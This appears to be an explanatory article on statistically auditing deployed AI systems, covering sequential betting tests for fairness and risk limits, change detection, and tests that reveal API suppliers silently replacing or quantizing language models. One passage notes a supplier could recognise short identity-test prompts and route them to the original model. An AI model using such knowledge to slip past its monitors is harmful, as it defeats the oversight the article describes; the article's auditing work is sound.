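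Chugg and colleagues compared betting with repeated ordinary tests on data about credit defaults, income and health insurance. Repeated tests without a correction produced far too many false alarms. They occasionally detected unfairness sooner than betting did, but only with a false-alarm rate above 50%. Dividing the permitted error rate among the tests mostly fixed the false alarms but made them slower than betting. When the researchers replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 steps, even the corrected tests sometimes exceeded their permitted false-alarm rate, but betting did not.

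No real lender has exactly equal approval rates, so a test for any gap at all will eventually reject almost every system. An auditor can instead allow a tolerance, such as 5 percentage points. She splits her wealth between two games, one for each direction of the gap, and subtracts the tolerance from each result before calculating the payoff. Detecting the lender's 10-point gap would then take about 1,450 pairs instead of 300.

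### Has the system broken its limit?

Not every change in the data harms a system's performance, so Podkopaev and Ramdas test whether a model's risk, meaning its average error or loss, has risen by more than an agreed tolerance. Before launch, they calculate an upper bound on the risk. During use, they keep updating a lower bound that holds at all times, and they raise an alarm when it exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance.

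Of the distortions tested on a network trained to read handwritten digits, only moving the digit within the image consistently raised the error rate by more than 10 percentage points. To a human eye, this is arguably the least harmful change, so an auditor can't judge from the look of new data whether a model will perform well on it.

The video platform's limit is a fixed number, 1 harmful video in 100, so the auditor can bet against it. Her stakes might triple her wealth for each harmful video and multiply it by about 0.98 for each harmless one. If the true rate is exactly 1 in 100, the average multiplier is 1. If the true rate is 3 in 100, she needs about 230 recommendations to raise an alarm, less than a week's sample of 500. Detecting a rate of 1.3 in 100 would take about 7,200 recommendations, or 14 weeks, even with stakes chosen for that rate.

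The absence of an alarm doesn't show that the platform complies. To show that, the auditor has to bet against the opposite claim, that the rate is at least 1 in 100. If the true rate is 0.6 in 100, she would need about 3,200 recommendations, or just over six weeks, to reject that claim.

### Has anything changed?

The test of the limit can become very slow to detect a rise if it runs for months, because the auditor keeps losing her bets while the platform behaves well. After ten weeks at 0.6 in 100, she would have so little money left that a sudden rise to 3 in 100 would take about eleven weeks to detect, whereas the faulty retraining in March lasted only two weeks.

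Change detection solves this by starting a new test at every observation and raising an alarm when any of these tests does. With fixed bets, the auditor can calculate this just by resetting her wealth to 1 whenever it falls below 1.

But so many tests will eventually produce a false alarm, so the 5% guarantee no longer applies. The auditor instead controls the average run length, the average time to a false alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas explain that if each test has a false-alarm risk of δ, the average run length is at least 1/δ observations. The old threshold of 20 would therefore guarantee an average of only 20 recommendations before a false alarm.

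Suppose the platform will accept one false alarm a year on average, or one per 26,000 recommendations. The auditor raises the threshold to 26,000, and detecting a jump from 0.6 to 3 in 100 takes about 770 recommendations, or a week and a half. For one false alarm every five years, it takes about 900, so making false alarms much rarer adds only a little delay.

Small changes are much harder to detect. If the auditor takes January's 0.6 as her baseline and wants to detect a rise to 0.8, she needs about 33,000 recommendations, which would take well over a year to collect at 500 a week. January's figure also has a margin of error, which makes the real comparison harder still.

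If an alarm has legal consequences, an auditor may want to limit the chance of ever raising a false one. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) notes that this stricter guarantee often delays detection. *CENTRY* (2026) points out that current methods for monitoring risk over time detect that it has crossed a threshold, but don't estimate which data, hardware or model was responsible.

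### Is this still the same model?

A customer who rents a language model may want to know whether the supplier has replaced it. A two-sample test checks whether answers from the original model and answers from the current one could come from the same source.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares two sets of answers to the same prompt, position by position. If answers within each set agree at more positions than answers from different sets, the models that produced them probably differ. With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real change) of 77.4% against changes such as watermarking and quantization, which stores a model's parameters with less precision to save money.

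In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints (suppliers' access points, each for one model) that offered Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave different answers from the model Meta had published. Each audit cost less than $1.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found much lower power in its own tests. For a smaller quantized model, power stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, about the rate at which the test would raise an alarm by chance. Running the same model on different software could also cause a false result. An auditor should therefore measure the test's power on her own prompts before she treats the absence of an alarm as reassuring.

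#### Watching endpoints every hour

Cheaper tests make frequent monitoring possible. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends a model the letter "x" and requests a single token (a word or part of a word) in reply. Some suppliers also return log probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each possible token. These vary slightly between identical requests, so the test compares averages. It could detect a single step of fine-tuning. At GPT-4.1 prices, running it hourly would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test.

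The team monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or about 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, whose users might expect more stability, and none occurred at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Two suppliers replied that they couldn't share details, and two others didn't answer. Nobody confirmed the changes, so the figures are estimates. The alarm threshold also has no proven false-alarm rate.

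Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, detect changes to a model using only the text it returns. Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many suppliers, also returned log probabilities. They look for prompts for which the model is almost equally likely to start its answer with either of two words, because a tiny change in its parameters can then make it always choose the same one.

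One prompt isn't enough, because an unchanged model that is evenly divided between two words gives the same word three times in a row a quarter of the time. The chance of this happening on five independent prompts at once is about one in a thousand. The researchers checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days, usually with five prompts and three answers to each. Eight endpoints changed and stayed changed for at least four days. A public changelog confirmed one of these cases, in which the host Together AI had redirected a Mistral model's name to an entirely different model.

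#### Partial replacements and honest differences

A supplier may send only some requests to another model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) estimates how many by requesting random numbers or strings, because each model's supposedly random answers follow their own pattern. Suppose 2% of the original model's answers and 52% of the substitute's look untypical of the original. If 17% of the answers at an endpoint look untypical, the substitute is handling about (17 − 2) / (52 − 2) = 30% of requests. On pairs of models different enough to tell apart, the method detected a 30% replacement 85% of the time, with false alarms in 1.7% of cases.

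It also flagged 14 of 15 pairs of suppliers that offered the same model. The researchers attribute this to real differences in quantization and computing software, so a positive result doesn't prove that a supplier has cheated. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) allows for such differences by calibrating its test on many legitimate ways of running a model. The test met its false-alarm criterion on all 26 honest endpoints and detected a 10% replacement with a few hundred requests.

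A new model matters to a fairness or safety audit mainly if it behaves differently from the old one. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a test that uses betting to compare two models' scores for a chosen behaviour, such as toxicity. A small neural network learns from earlier answers how to place the next bet. The researchers fine-tuned three models to remove their safety training and saved ten versions of each. Even among the versions closest to the original Llama model, the test detected almost 80% using up to 2,000 answers. Its false-alarm rate stayed below 5%.

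The behavioural test needs a reliable way to score the behaviour, and it can miss a fault that appears only in response to rare prompts. The auditor also needs answers from the original model, which she has to collect in advance if the supplier may retire it. It makes sense to run a cheap identity test every hour and start the behavioural test when the identity test raises an alarm. The behavioural test should also run on a schedule, in case the supplier recognises the identity test's short prompts and sends them to the original model.

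### Late labels, small groups and many metrics

A test of whether a lender's decisions are correct has to wait until borrowers repay or default. Podkopaev and Ramdas's method can use labels (the true outcomes) that arrive late, but its alarm will then be late too. Missing labels are a bigger problem when they are not missing at random. The lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, and more data on approved applicants won't solve this problem.

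Where labels are merely expensive, a second model can provide most of them. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine many machine-made labels with a few true ones. Suppose the video platform's classifier flags 1.5% of 100,000 recommendations. Reviewers check a random sample of 500 others and find 0.6% harmful, but the classifier flags 1.4% of that sample. The corrected estimate is

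1.5 + (0.6 − 1.4) = 0.7%

If the reviewers check new videos every week, the correction adapts when slang confuses the classifier. The false-alarm guarantee holds however bad the classifier is, though a bad one helps less. Methods that use no true labels need assumptions about the model's accuracy that Zhang, Cai and colleagues consider difficult to validate. In medicine, *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes a system in which a language model extracts diagnoses from radiology reports to check an imaging AI. The review warns that these substitute labels may also be wrong, so people still need to examine the disputed cases.

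Any fairness test takes longer when one group is small. If a lender decides 1,000 cases a month and 3% come from the smaller group, the auditor gets 30 new pairs a month. Collecting the 300 pairs in the earlier example would take her ten months, however many cases she has from the larger group.

Testing many metrics brings back the problem of repeated testing. With 20 independent metrics, each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The auditor can correct for this by dividing her starting wealth among 20 games, which raises the threshold for each from 20 to 400. An alarm about the lender would then take about 600 pairs instead of 300, a modest increase for 20 metrics. The auditor has to list the metrics in advance. If she adds one because it already looks bad, the guarantee no longer applies.

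An auditor who only needs to know whether anything differs can combine the evidence. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) merges the results from many test prompts into one decision about an endpoint, using a method that works even when only a few prompts reveal that the model was replaced.

### When the system shapes its own test data

Many ordinary tests assume that observations are independent or that their order doesn't matter. A feedback loop violates this assumption. For example, a lender's decisions this month may influence who applies next month.

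The betting test's false-alarm guarantee still holds under feedback and retraining. It only requires that, given everything that has happened so far, both groups have the same chance of approval in the next pair. Even if past rejections discourage applicants and retraining lowers both approval rates from 50% to 30%, the next bet is fair as long as the rates are equal. The auditor must also choose cases at random or know how likely each one was to enter the sample.

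The limit tests have weaker support because Podkopaev and Ramdas, like Zhang, Cai and colleagues, assume that observations are independent, even if their distribution changes over time. Statisticians can restate similar bounds for the expected risk at each step given the past, but the published guarantees don't necessarily cover a recommender that learns from its own viewers.

Detection is not guaranteed in general. Chugg and colleagues say their test will eventually detect any gap that stays above some minimum size, but this seems too strong if the gap can change direction. If each retraining overcorrected the last, so that the lender favoured men one week and women the next, the gap could always be 10 points. The auditor would have no consistent side to bet on, and her wealth might never reach 20. The estimate of 300 pairs also assumes a steady gap.

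A feedback loop can also close a gap without making the system fairer. If the women with the weakest applications gave up after repeated rejections, those who still applied would have stronger applications on average. Their approval rate could rise to match the men's. The test would then correctly find no gap among current applicants, but the data would not include the women who had given up.

Predictions can also change the outcomes an auditor uses to check them. Suppose a hospital's AI flags 100 patients, 60 of whom would deteriorate without treatment. Doctors treat all 100 and prevent 40 of those cases. Only 20 patients deteriorate, so the AI appears to have been right 20% of the time instead of 60%. More data would make the auditor more certain of the wrong figure. In *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues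 (2023) used simulations to compare six ways to monitor such systems. The procedures differed in how fast they detected problems, how easy their results were to interpret and which assumptions about cause and effect they required.

Randomisation can separate a prediction from its effects. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes an intervention test for whether predictions change outcomes, which an operator can repeat at set intervals. The video platform could fairly easily show a small random share of viewers a list that ignores the model's predictions, as long as its safety filters stayed on. Withholding warnings at random would be much harder for a hospital to justify, so its auditor may have to rely on assumptions about what would have happened without treatment.
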